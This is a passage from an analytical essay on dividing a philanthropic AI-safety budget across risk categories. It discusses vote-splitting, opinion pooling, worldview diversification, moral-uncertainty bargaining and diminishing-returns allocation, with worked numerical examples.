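Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed a general test for this kind of vote splitting. Clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. A voting rule passes if adding another clone to a group does not change whether a member of that group wins, or which outsider wins if none does. Tideman also proposed a rule that compares candidates in pairs and builds a ranking from the results, starting with the largest margins. It passes the test in all or almost all cases, but it is not designed to produce proportional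 shares.

Voting rules can more easily survive splitting and merging because ballots contain more information than a list of weights. Rankings can show which candidates are clones, whereas two weights of 17.5 could belong to two halves of a split rogue AI category or to two unrelated risks. A funder could add this information by rating how similar its categories are, but that would require more judgements.

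*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes a stricter test for elections that resembles budgeting by category. The test first treats each group of clones as a single candidate, then runs the election again within the winning group. The result should be the same as if all the candidates had competed directly. The heaviest-category rule fails the equivalent test after rogue AI has been split. If the funder chooses a category and then a pathway within it, concentration wins with 25, and then open seizure wins with 15. If all the pathways compete directly, misuse and gradual disempowerment tie for first place with 20 each.

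### Combining the weights of several advisers

To divide a budget proportionally, the funder needs a single set of weights, but advisers disagree, so the funder also needs a rule for combining their weights. Suppose one adviser gives rogue AI, misuse and concentration weights of 80, 10 and 10, and another gives them 10, 80 and 10. If the funder averages the weights, rogue AI gets 45. If the funder first merges misuse and concentration, the first adviser's weights become 80 and 20 and the second's become 10 and 90, so rogue AI still gets 45.

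Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two advisers is the square root of the product of their weights. The means usually don't add up to 100, so the funder has to scale them. With three categories, the mean is 28.3 for rogue AI and 28.3 and 10 for the other two, so rogue AI gets 42.5% after scaling. If misuse and concentration are merged, their combined category has a mean of 42.4, and rogue AI's share falls to 40%. The merger moves $2.5m of a $100m budget away from rogue AI, although neither adviser has changed their mind.

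Merging raises the score because the geometric mean penalises disagreement. The two advisers disagree sharply about misuse alone, but less about misuse and concentration together, so the merged category scores 42.4, compared with 38.3 for its two parts combined. A merged category can never score less than the sum of its parts. Merging therefore never increases the other categories' shares of the budget, and it reduces them whenever the advisers disagree about how to divide the merged weight.

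*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives an example in which the geometric mean changes a probability that two people agree on. Both think there is a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. If they combine their probabilities for heavy rain, light rain and no rain, the chance of no rain rises to about 51.5%. It stays at 50% if they use only "rain" and "no rain".

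Medians can do even worse. Imagine three advisers who give rogue AI, misuse and concentration these weights:

| Adviser | Rogue AI | Misuse | Concentration | Misuse and concentration merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Second | 60 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Third | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Median | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

With three categories, the medians add up to only 80, so scaling them to 100 gives rogue AI 75% of the money. With two, they already add up to 100, and rogue AI gets 60%. A funder that prefers medians because extreme answers affect them less should take them once, for a fixed list of pathways, and then add up the results by category.

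Weighted averages are essentially the only way to avoid this problem. In his lecture, Wagner proves a theorem from his 1981 book with Keith Lehrer that applies to dividing a fixed sum of money as well as to probabilities. The first condition is that the combined weight of a category must depend only on the advisers' weights for that category. The second is that if they all give it zero, the combined weight must also be zero. With three or more categories, only a weighted average meets both conditions. The proof again arrives at $f(a+b) = f(a)+f(b)$, except that $a$ and $b$ are now lists with one number from each adviser. Also in 1981, Kevin McConway showed that the first condition amounts to requiring that the funder get the same answer whether it merges categories before or after combining the advisers' weights.

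A weighted average can give one adviser more influence than another, but each adviser's influence has to be the same for every category. This is awkward if the advisers have different specialities. Suppose the funder gives the first of the original two advisers three-quarters of the influence over rogue AI, the second three-quarters of the influence over misuse, and both equal influence over concentration. The combined weights are 62.5, 62.5 and 10, which add up to 135. Scaling them to add up to 100 reduces concentration to 7.4, although both advisers gave it 10.

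Without the condition about zeros, the funder can mix the advisers' average with a division it chose in advance. For example, the advisers' average could count for 80% of each weight and the funder's long-term view for the other 20%. As with reserved money, the long-term view has to be about pathways, because dividing the 20% equally among the categories would bring back equal shares.

Rounding the combined weights causes a serious problem. If two advisers give a category 35 and 40, the average is 37.5, which is not allowed if all weights must be multiples of five. *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain* (Wagner, 2009) shows that when only a finite set of values is allowed, the only way to meet both conditions is to always adopt the same adviser's weights. Advisers can still answer in round numbers, as long as the funder does not round the combined weights.

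### What averaging gives up

Averaging is not always the best way to use what the advisers know. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who start with the same beliefs about two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know that the result was heads and then tails. Averaging their probabilities for the four possible sequences gives the true one only a third, while taking the geometric mean gives it 100%. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth.

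A funder can avoid much of this loss by having its advisers share their evidence before they set weights. In the coin example, the funder would then need no method of combining their weights. Advisers judging AI risks would still disagree somewhat, but less of the disagreement would come from one adviser knowing something that another did not.

With averaging, the order of steps also matters when news arrives. If each adviser revises their weights and the funder then averages them, the result usually differs from revising the old average directly. Elkin and Pettigrew do not think this counts heavily against averaging, because an adviser who expected the news has earned more influence. If two advisers began with equal influence and had given the event chances of 80% and 20%, the two methods agree when the first adviser's influence rises to 80%.

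A more practical worry is that advisers may exaggerate. Suppose an adviser thinks rogue AI should get 50% and expects two colleagues to say 30%. An honest answer would produce an average of 36.7%, but an answer of 90% would raise it to the 50% the adviser wants. In *Settling the Score*, Elkind, Suksompong and Teh compared several ways of combining people's proposals for dividing a budget. They found that averaging met most of their criteria but did not prevent this kind of manipulation. They think this could matter more in small groups whose members know each other well, which describes most panels of advisers. Asking advisers to explain their numbers would make exaggeration harder, though they would still be tempted to do it.

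### The price of proportional shares

Proportional shares work only if no expected harm is counted in more than one category. Suppose 5 points of expected harm come from cases in which a rogue AI recruits a criminal, and the advisers have counted them under both misalignment and misuse. As separate categories, these have weights of 35 and 20 and together get $55m. If the funder merges them and notices the overlap, the merged category has a weight of 50 out of a new total of 95. It gets $52.6m, and funding for concentration rises from $25m to $26.3m. The funder can prevent this by making the shared cases a separate pathway, or by assigning them to one category, before it divides any money.

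Probabilities can cause the same trouble even when the categories do not overlap. If cyberattacks and biological attacks each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%, not 20%. A funder that used these chances as weights would give the merged category slightly less than it would give the two separate categories combined. Expected harm is a better basis because the merged category's expected harm equals the sum of its parts, provided that the advisers do not count the same harm twice. They need to be careful about this with extinction, since a second catastrophe cannot kill people who died in the first.

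A bigger problem with proportional shares is that they don't depend on how much good the money can do. Gradual disempowerment would get $20m under either set of categories, even if there were only $5m of useful research to fund. The other $15m would then achieve very little, while a less serious risk might have excellent projects without funding. A funder that wants its money to do the most good would have to compare projects by what the next dollar achieves.

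The proof shows that, if the only information about each category is its weight, any rule other than dividing the money in proportion to expected harm will sometimes give a different result when somebody redraws the categories. It does not show that a funder should use the proportional rule. A funder might accept a small change of this kind in return for a minimum that keeps a promising team employed.

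### When the weights themselves are equal

A funder that has no idea how the risks compare might weight them equally. This follows the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle works well for a die because the six faces are alike in every way that affects how it lands.

If a funder is indifferent among the possibilities it lists and so weights them equally, the weight of each AI risk depends on the list. Weighting the five pathways equally gives rogue AI a weight of 20. Weighting carving A's three categories equally, and then the pathways within each, gives it 11.1, and doing the same with carving B gives it 25. If the funder then divides the money in proportion to these weights, every pathway gets exactly what it would have got under equal shares. The rule is carving-invariant,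 but the division of the budget still depends on the carving because the weights do.

This is a deliberate choice, unlike the tendency towards equal shares in the experiments. Even a perfectly consistent adviser would have to give different answers for different lists of risk categories.

One response is to apply the principle of indifference to the most detailed list available, but it is hard to say which list that is. In the AI Risk Repository, AI system safety would get 14.3% of the weight if the funder weighted the seven domains equally, and 25% if it weighted the 24 subdomains equally, because six of the subdomains belong to that domain.

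Even rough knowledge of the risks is therefore more useful than a principle for setting weights without any. An adviser who is sure only that misalignment is more serious than misuse, and misuse more serious than mistakes, has a reason not to weight them equally. If several sets of weights fit what the adviser knows, the funder can calculate the budget for each and see how much the uncertainty changes it.

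Indifference does less harm when it divides a total that the funder has already settled. The two types of rogue AI got 17.5 each because the advisers had settled on 35 for the pathway and had no reason to think either type more dangerous. If there had been three types, each would have got about 11.7, and the budgets of the other four pathways would not have changed.

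## Dividing money among worldviews instead of risks

Advisers who accept the same probabilities may still disagree about a budget because they differ over whether people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, or over how far to trust arguments that nobody can test. A funder could average their weights, or it could divide its money among the worldviews and let people who hold each one spend that share by their own standards. Dividing the money this way would avoid the question of whether secretly loyal AI counts as misalignment or concentration of power, but someone would have to decide how many worldviews there are.

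### How Open Philanthropy planned to do it

Karnofsky called this practice *worldview diversification* and gave several reasons for it, including diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews to choose from. One sum does 5 units of good if it goes to the best worldview's projects, and 1 unit if it goes to any other's. Spending all ten sums on the best worldview would do twice as much good as spending one there, or 10 units, while spending one sum on each worldview would do 14.

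This calculation assumes that the ten worldviews favour different projects. If all but the best one were variations on a single worldview and favoured the same projects, the nine sums spent on those projects would do at most 2 units of good, and all ten sums together would do at most 7. The funder would then do better to back only the best worldview.

Another reason was fairness. Karnofsky imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might well decide that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on each of the others' causes. This argument also leaves open how many people take part in the agreement, and whether two who agree about nearly everything should count as one.

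Even if a funder compares all grants in the same unit, the choice of unit can change which grants look best. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken's life matters 1% as much as a human's and that it does not matter at all. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and campaigns against cages look much better because they help so many chickens per dollar. If the unit is a chicken's life, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so charities that help humans look better.

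By 2018 Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. Most of the worldviews differed on whether a funder should judge grants mainly by their effects on the long-term future, and whether animals such as chickens matter enough to count. The answers to these two yes-or-no questions can combine in four ways, but the two long-termist worldviews led to much the same grants, whatever they implied about animals, so the funder expected to treat them as one.

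If every worldview had received an equal share, this merger would have cut the long-termist share of the money from half to a third, even though nobody had become less concerned about the long-term future. Each of the two near-termist worldviews would have gone from a quarter to a third. The funder merged the two long-termist worldviews because they led to the same funding choices, which is an odd reason to give them less money.

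Karnofsky called an equal split blunt and unprincipled, though useful as a starting point, and expected the long-termist buckets to get at least half the capital. The final shares were to depend on how plausible each worldview was, how much would be at stake if it were true, and what deals its supporters might have made with supporters of the others. If the funder measures plausibility by credence (the probability it gives to a worldview being right), merging worldviews does not distort the split, because two long-termist worldviews with credences of 30% each become one with 60%.

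The plan also set aside about 10% for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy then split this bucket in two. It would spend half as a fixed percentage of each year's giving, and the other half whenever it could do the most good. The split took no money from other buckets, because Open Philanthropy had already settled on the 10%.

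Under the plan, staff would write down their own preferred numbers and the funder would look at the medians. This might have caused trouble because medians can change when two items on a list are merged, as the example with three advisers showed. The result could have depended on whether staff filled in four worldviews or three.

### When one theory turns out to be two

Philosophers face the same difficulty with moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you do not know which moral theory is right. The simplest proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you think most likely. It resembles giving the whole budget to the category with the most weight, and it fails in the same way.

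In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Sophie, who must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in a form of utilitarianism that permits the killing and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so My Favourite Theory permits it. Sophie then learns that there are two slightly different forms of this utilitarianism, and gives each of them 30%. Both permit the killing, but the theory that forbids it now has the most credence, so My Favourite Theory forbids it, even though Sophie is still 60% confident that the killing is permissible.

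MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of *theory-individuation*, or how to decide what counts as one theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had proposed in 2014 that two theories are versions of the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice in which they require different actions. By this test, Sophie could treat the two forms of utilitarianism as one if they differed only about choices that would never come up.

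But almost any difference between theories could matter someday. In MacAskill and colleagues' reply, Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, on which benefits count for more if they go to people who are worse off. Tracy is unsure exactly how much more, and so gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions and the other 2% to utilitarianism. The 98 versions agree about the choice Tracy faces now and differ only in some very rare cases. They are still separate theories by Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion, so Tracy has to follow utilitarianism, the theory with the highest credence, despite being 98% confident that it is wrong.

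Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this objection fails. It might rest on the idea that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead people through a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Or it might rest on a feeling that the 98 versions belong together. In that case there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory could use it. This is a fair answer to the objection, but a funder would still need to know what the non-arbitrary grouping is.

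Gustafsson rejects My Favourite Theory anyway, for a different reason. Suppose you are evenly divided between two theories and are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the paper supports and 1 according to the other. My Favourite Theory recommends the risky option in either case. But whichever theory is true, the paper has only a 60% chance of supporting it. Both theories therefore value the risky option at an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the safe option's 4. Similarly, a funder that moved all its money every time a new argument changed its favourite worldview could do worse according to every worldview it takes seriously.

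The rule of choosing the option most likely to be right avoids the problem of counting theories, since Sophie's two forms of utilitarianism together give the killing a 60% chance of being permissible. But a funder using this rule has to be careful how it lists its options. Suppose it has 60% credence that misalignment should come first and 40% that misuse should. If it splits the 60% evenly between audits and monitoring as the best grant, each has a 30% chance of being right, and the misuse grant wins with 40%.

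### Shares in proportion to credence

Giving each worldview a share of the money equal to its credence avoids both problems. This is the proportional rule again, with credences as the weights.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend this way of dividing donations. Their example is Jane, who is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money according to her credence in each theory. They say this split is appealing partly because the charities neither help nor hinder each other and because, according to both theories, the donation is one of the most important moral decisions Jane will make.

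The appeal might also come from people's habit of spreading money evenly. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, replies that the intuition about moral theories holds up much better on reflection than that habit does. This reply rests on one philosopher's intuitions, so it will not persuade everyone. But dividing by credence at least avoids the mistake of an even split, because it does not depend on the number of items on the list.

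Suppose a funder has $100m and is unsure whether to prioritise misalignment, misuse or concentration. It has credences of 50%, 20% and 30% in the views that put each of these first. It could appoint a representative for each view, who would spend that view's share of the money as they think best.

| Pathway | Misalignment first | Misuse first | Concentration first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | $35m | $0 | $0 | $35m |
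| Secretly loyal AI | $10m | $0 | $12m | $22m |
| Open seizure of power | $0 | $0 | $15m | $15m |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | $0 | $20m | $0 | $20m |
| Gradual disempowerment | $5m | $0 | $3m | $8m |

Work on secretly loyal AI gets money from two representatives, and neither has to claim it as part of their own subject. If the funder later splits the concentration view into two versions with 15% credence each that favour the same grants, the totals stay the same.

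The old problem can still return in two ways. A representative might divide their money equally among a list of categories, making their choices depend on that list. The people who supply the credences may also drift towards equal numbers, as they do with weights for risks. The danger is greatest when the worldviews have the same names as the risk categories, because people may then give each heading a probability without thinking much about the beliefs behind it.

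### Letting the representatives bargain

Simply giving each worldview a proportional share can waste money when worldviews conflict. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, Jane is evenly torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. The first theory's representative would pay for fertility treatment and the second's for contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Yet both would rather pay for malaria nets than achieve nothing. AI funders could face the same problem if one paid to bring AI development into a single, closely supervised project and another paid to keep it spread among several companies. Both might prefer to fund alignment audits.

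Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the representatives make contracts. Each starts with a proportional share and agrees to a deal only if it improves on what would happen without one. To work out which deal they would reach, they use a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had earlier explored a version that includes credences. It chooses the option that maximises

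$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of the option according to theory $i$, $d_i$ is the value of the *disagreement point* (what happens if there is no deal) according to the same theory, and $p_i$ is the credence in that theory. The symbol $\prod$ denotes the product of the terms for all the theories.

Suppose two representatives with credences of 40% and 60% are dividing a budget. Each cares only about how much goes to their own cause, and neither cause gets anything without a deal. If the first cause gets a fraction $x$ of the money, the product is

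$$x^{0.4}(1-x)^{0.6},$$

which is largest when $x = 0.4$. Now replace the second theory with two identical copies that have credences of 30% each. The last term becomes $(1-x)^{0.3}(1-x)^{0.3}$. This equals $(1-x)^{0.6}$, because $x^a x^b = x^{a+b}$, so the best division is the same as before. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence and count it as an advantage over My Favourite Theory.

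The exponents keep the split from changing when a funder lists the same worldview twice. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave them out and say that the difference is unimportant for their purposes, but it could matter to a funder that changes its list of worldviews. Suppose two representatives with equal credences can improve on the disagreement point by a total of 9 points, split in any way. Without exponents, the formula gives each of them 4.5. If the funder then lists one of the worldviews as two identical copies, that side's gain appears twice in the product, and the best deal gives it 6 points and the other side 3. With the exponents, both sides still get 4.5.

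Since the formula multiplies the gains, it does not need a common unit for the theories' values. If somebody multiplies all of one theory's values by a thousand, every deal's product grows by the same factor, so the same deal still has the largest product. A representative therefore gains nothing by insisting that their worldview has far more at stake. This prevents a worldview with a tiny credence from taking the whole budget, but Karnofsky thought that a worldview with much more at stake should get somewhat more money.

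### The disagreement point

It is harder to say what would happen without a deal when a funder imagines a negotiation between theories than when two companies negotiate. The funder has to assume some outcome, and that choice can change the result considerably.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider, as one option, setting each theory's disagreement value at its worst available outcome. They describe a grant-maker with four applications who is torn between a theory on which all sentient creatures count and one on which only humans do.

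| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would choose the rat experiments, since every other application is at least as good according to both theories. If the two theories are equally credible and the grant-maker discards the rat experiments before bargaining starts, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with a product of 5 × 9, or 45. (The formula's square roots do not affect the ranking.) If the rat experiments stay on the list, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, and cash transfers win with 60 × 10, or 600, against 65 × 9, or 585, for eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring such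 options when setting the disagreement point, so that they cannot change the winner.

They also consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. Lloyd objects that this penalises caution. Suppose a funder has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The representative for health cares more about the first dollars than about later ones, and so would accept a smaller certain share rather than risk losing the lottery and getting nothing. The best bargain then gives health only half of the money instead of 60%. Aversion to risk seems a poor reason to cut health's funding by a sixth.

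Both problems go away if each representative keeps a proportional share of the budget when they can't reach a deal. Nobody would spend their share on the rat experiments, so that application has no effect. The health representative can always spend 60% of the budget on health, so a deal can't leave them worse off than that.

Some decisions cannot be divided, such as whether to support a particular law. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the funder's credence in their worldview, and letting the representatives make deals before the draw. They also offer a version in which the funder takes the option most likely to win, since many people dislike settling moral questions by chance. That version can reintroduce vote splitting if the larger side is divided between two drafts of a law and makes no deal.

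### Near-copies

Clone independence covers identical copies of a theory, but the worldviews a funder might merge or split are seldom identical, and even a small difference between them can change where a lot of money goes.

Suppose a funder has $100m for alignment audits and for monitoring AI systems while they are in use. It has 40% credence in a view that puts concentration first, whose representative strongly prefers audits. It has 60% credence in a view that puts misalignment first. Half of that view's supporters think audits are better by 2 points, and the other half think monitoring is better by 1 point. If the funder treats these supporters as one group and averages their opinions, their representative prefers audits by half a point. Both representatives then choose audits, which get the whole $100m.

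If the funder instead counts the two halves as separate worldviews with 30% credence each, its uncertainty is the same as before, but the supporters of monitoring now have their own representative. Monitoring gets $30m under proportional shares, and also under the bargaining formula if the disagreement point is each worldview's worst outcome.

This happens because a representative's share of the money depends only on credence, which is also why the method doesn't need common units. A representative with 30% of the credence controls 30% of the money whether they prefer monitoring by 1 point or by 1,000. Within a single worldview, a mild preference can lose to a stronger one. A funder could limit this effect by counting people as holding separate worldviews only if they disagree about how to judge grants, not just about which grant is slightly better. The misalignment supporters in this example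 all judge grants the same way, so they would share a representative under this rule. But the rule is a convention, and two sensible funders could disagree about what counts as a separate worldview.

### Deciding one programme at a time

The result can also depend on how many decisions the representatives discuss at once. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny is evenly torn between two moral theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1m to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of extinction. According to a utilitarian theory, killing is slightly better than letting two die, and the extinction work is much better than helping the homeless. According to common-sense morality, killing is much worse, and helping the homeless is slightly better. If Jenny settles each choice separately, the formula gives a coin toss both times.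 If she settles them together, each theory's representative gives way on the choice that matters less under that theory, so she lets the two die and funds the extinction work. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*.

A funder with separate programmes would have the same problem. Suppose it has $50m for technical research and $50m for policy, and is equally undecided between prioritising misalignment and prioritising concentration. The misalignment representative cares nine times as much about the research programme as about the policy one, and the concentration representative has the opposite priorities.

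| Project | Favoured by | Programmes settled separately | Programmes settled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Misalignment representative | $25m | $50m |
| Research on detecting secret loyalties | Concentration representative | $25m | $0 |
| Rules on testing for loss of control | Misalignment representative | $25m | $0 |
| Rules limiting what executives can do with AI | Concentration representative | $25m | $50m |

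If each representative assigns 9 points to getting their way on the whole programme they consider more important and 1 point to getting their way on the other, each scores 5 when the funder settles the programmes separately and 9 when it settles them together, so both prefer the joint decision. But merging the programmes doubles the money for two projects and ends it for the other two, even though the credences and worldviews haven't changed. A funder that has removed risk categories from its method can therefore reintroduce their effect through the way it organises its programmes.

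Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a natural answer to how many decisions to consider at once. People should choose among all the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider both her choices together, so she should. By the same reasoning, a board that approves the annual budget in one meeting should let the representatives bargain over all of it. This seems right, but no board can settle the next 20 years of grants in one meeting. If the representatives might want to trade money this year for money in five years, the result still depends on how far ahead the board can plan.

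Greaves and Cotton-Barratt saw no good way to choose. This was one reason they tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value across theories. They were less critical in the version they published later, where, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they wrote that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

A funder's simplest remedy is to give each representative a single budget to spend in any programme. In the example, the misalignment representative would put all $50m into alignment research, the concentration representative would put all $50m into rules for executives, and they would reach the better result without bargaining. Open Philanthropy did nearly the opposite because it found that stable budgets for each focus area helped specialist staff to plan and saved them from comparing every grant with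 the options in every other field. The more money a funder commits in this way, the less its representatives can move to the programmes they care about most.

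## Ranking projects by what the next dollar does

Proportional shares gave gradual disempowerment $20m even if there was only $5m of useful research to fund. A funder can avoid this waste by giving each dollar to whichever project would do the most good with it, instead of setting shares. The good a project would do with its next dollar is its marginal value, which usually falls as the project grows because a sensible team does its most useful work first.

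Suppose a funder has $12m to divide among three projects. One audits AI systems for hidden aims, another develops tests for secret loyalties, and the third screens orders for synthetic DNA so that terrorists cannot buy the ingredients of a virus. At first, auditing does 10 units of good per $1m, loyalty tests do 6 and screening does 4. Each $1m spent on a project lowers that project's value by 1 for auditing and loyalty tests, and by 0.5 for screening.

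Auditing gets the first $4m, which lowers its return on the next $1m to 6 units, the same as loyalty tests. Those two then get $2m each, which lowers both returns to 4, the same as screening. All three share the last $4m. Auditing ends up with $7m, loyalty tests with $3m and screening with $2m, and another dollar would do equally well in any of them.

Now suppose the funder first gives $6m each to misalignment and misuse, and ranks projects only within each category. Loyalty tests could go in either.

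| Project | No category budgets | Loyalty tests under misalignment | Loyalty tests under misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | $7.0m | $5.0m | $6.0m |
| Loyalty tests | $3.0m | $1.0m | $3.3m |
| DNA screening | $2.0m | $6.0m | $2.7m |
| Total good done | 66.0 | 58.0 | 65.3 |

When loyalty tests are classed under misalignment, the last dollar spent on screening does 1 unit of good per $1m, while the next dollar spent on auditing would do 5. Classing the tests under misuse avoids most of this loss, but only because of these particular numbers.

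Without category budgets, the funder is choosing the amounts $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$ for its $n$ projects so as to maximise

$$V(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n = \$12\text{m},$$

where $V$ is the total good done. Categories do not appear anywhere in this problem, so redrawing them cannot change the answer. The rule is carving-invariant. Dividing a project makes no difference either, provided that the evaluator divides its value too. If the auditing team sends in two applications, each for half the work, the value of each should fall twice as fast, and together they still get $7m. An evaluator who gives both halves the original values has counted the same work twice.

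The research organisation Rethink Priorities made a similar argument when it announced a fund that gives across causes. It objected to setting a budget for each cause and then choosing projects within it, because the other projects in a cause can overshadow a good one. Budgets based on a cause's average or past results can also go out of date as the value of the next dollar changes.

Some funders already use a system without category budgets. In *Lightcone Commons* (July 2026), Oliver Habryka announced a shared platform for funders. Each funder or evaluator enters an order for funding projects. For example, all the money might go to one project until another dollar there would do only as much good as a dollar given to a second. Both would then receive money until a dollar given to a third would do as much good. As of November, the platform's first round was expected to give away about $45m,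 according to Manifund.

### Giving each category a curve

A board planning next year's spending cannot rank projects that nobody has proposed yet. It might instead estimate the benefit of spending in each category as a whole, and divide the budget to maximise the total benefit. The choice of categories can then affect the division again.

Suppose the board assumes that $x$ dollars spent on a category of weight $w$ do $w\sqrt{x}$ units of good, so that four times the money does twice the good. The next dollar then does

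$$\frac{w}{2\sqrt{x}}$$

units. At the best division this must be the same for every category, since otherwise the board could gain by moving a dollar. So $\sqrt{x}$ is proportional to $w$, and each category's share is proportional to $w^2$. Squared weights already failed the test of splitting misalignment in two, and a reasonable assumption about diminishing returns has led straight back to them.

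Under carving A, the weights are 65 for misalignment, 20 for misuse and 15 for concentration. Their squares are 4,225, 400 and 225, so misuse gets 400 out of 4,850, or 8.2% of the money. Under carving B, the weights are 35 for misalignment, 20 for misuse, 25 for concentration and 20 for gradual disempowerment, and squaring them gives misuse 400 out of 2,650, or 15.1%. Switching from A to B therefore raises misuse's share, whereas it lowered that share when all categories got equal amounts. A team can gain money under equal shares by splitting its category, but under squared weights it gains by merging its category with another.

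The mistake lies in adding the weights. Carving A's misalignment category contains rogue AI (35), secretly loyal AI (10) and gradual disempowerment (20). If each pathway has its own square-root curve, then $65\sqrt{x}$ is what $x$ dollars would do if all three pathways could have the whole amount at once. In fact they have to share it. The best way to share it is in proportion to their squared weights, and the most good it can do is

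$$\sqrt{35^2 + 10^2 + 20^2}\,\sqrt{x} \approx 41.5\sqrt{x}.$$

The category's weight should therefore be 41.5, the square root of the sum of the squares. Concentration under carving B should have a weight of about 18.0 instead of 25. Under either carving, the squares of these weights then add up to 2,350, and misuse gets 400 out of 2,350, or 17.0%.

The table shows the whole $100m. In the two middle columns, the board adds up the weights to get each category's share, then divides that share among the pathways as well as it can.

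| Pathway | Weights added, carving A | Weights added, carving B | Weights derived from pathways, any carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | $61.9m | $46.2m | $52.1m |
| Secretly loyal AI | $5.1m | $7.3m | $4.3m |
| Open seizure of power | $4.6m | $16.3m | $9.6m |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | $8.2m | $15.1m | $17.0m |
| Gradual disempowerment | $20.2m | $15.1m | $17.0m |

Open seizure gets more than three times as much under B as under A. Its weight is the same, but it gets more under B because it shares a category there.

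Weights of 35, 10 and 20 combine to make 41.5 because a weight in this formula measures how much good a given sum can do, and three pathways that share $1m cannot each get the good of a whole million. If the weights were shares of expected harm, they would add up to 65. A funder that puts its advisers' estimates of expected harm into a formula with diminishing returns is using one number for both expected harm and the good a given sum can do.

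### How quickly returns diminish

The square root is only one possibility. If $x$ dollars do $w x^a$ units of good, with $a$ between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives shares proportional to

$$w^{1/(1-a)}.$$

The square root is the case $a = 0.5$, where the exponent is 2. As $a$ approaches 1, returns hardly diminish, and the exponent grows until almost the whole budget goes to the category with the largest weight. As $a$ approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1 and the shares approach the weights themselves. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does about twice the good implies that $a$ is about 0.30 and the exponent about 1.43.

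| How the good done grows with money | Misuse under A, weights added | Misuse under B, weights added | Misuse with pathway curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Ten times the money does twice the good ($a \approx 0.30$) | 14.2% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| Square root ($a = 0.5$) | 8.2% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Nearly constant returns ($a = 0.8$) | 0.3% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

In the logarithmic case, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good. The next dollar does $w/x$ units, so the best shares are proportional to $w$. It is also the case in which the board can safely add weights. If a category with total weight $W$ divides $X$ dollars among its pathways in the best way, each pathway gets $x_i = X w_i / W$, and the good done is

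$$\sum_i w_i \log x_i = W \log X + \text{a constant}.$$

The constant depends on the pathways' weights but not on $X$, so it doesn't affect how much money the category should get. The category behaves exactly like a single pathway of weight $W$. When returns are logarithmic, dividing the budget in proportion to weight therefore does the most good. For any other curve in this family, a board that adds weights gives too much to categories that contain several pathways.

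The funder also has to account for other funders' spending, since returns diminish with the total that a pathway receives from everyone. Suppose others already spend $100m, with $60m going to rogue AI, $5m to secretly loyal AI, $5m to open seizure, $20m to misuse and $10m to gradual disempowerment. With logarithmic returns, the combined $200m should be divided in proportion to the weights, so the target is $70m for rogue AI, $20m for secretly loyal AI, and so on. To bring each pathway up to its target, the funder should give $10m to rogue AI, $15m to secretly loyal AI, $25m to open seizure, $20m to misuse and $30m to gradual disempowerment. It would get the same answer by topping up the categories first and then the pathways inside them.

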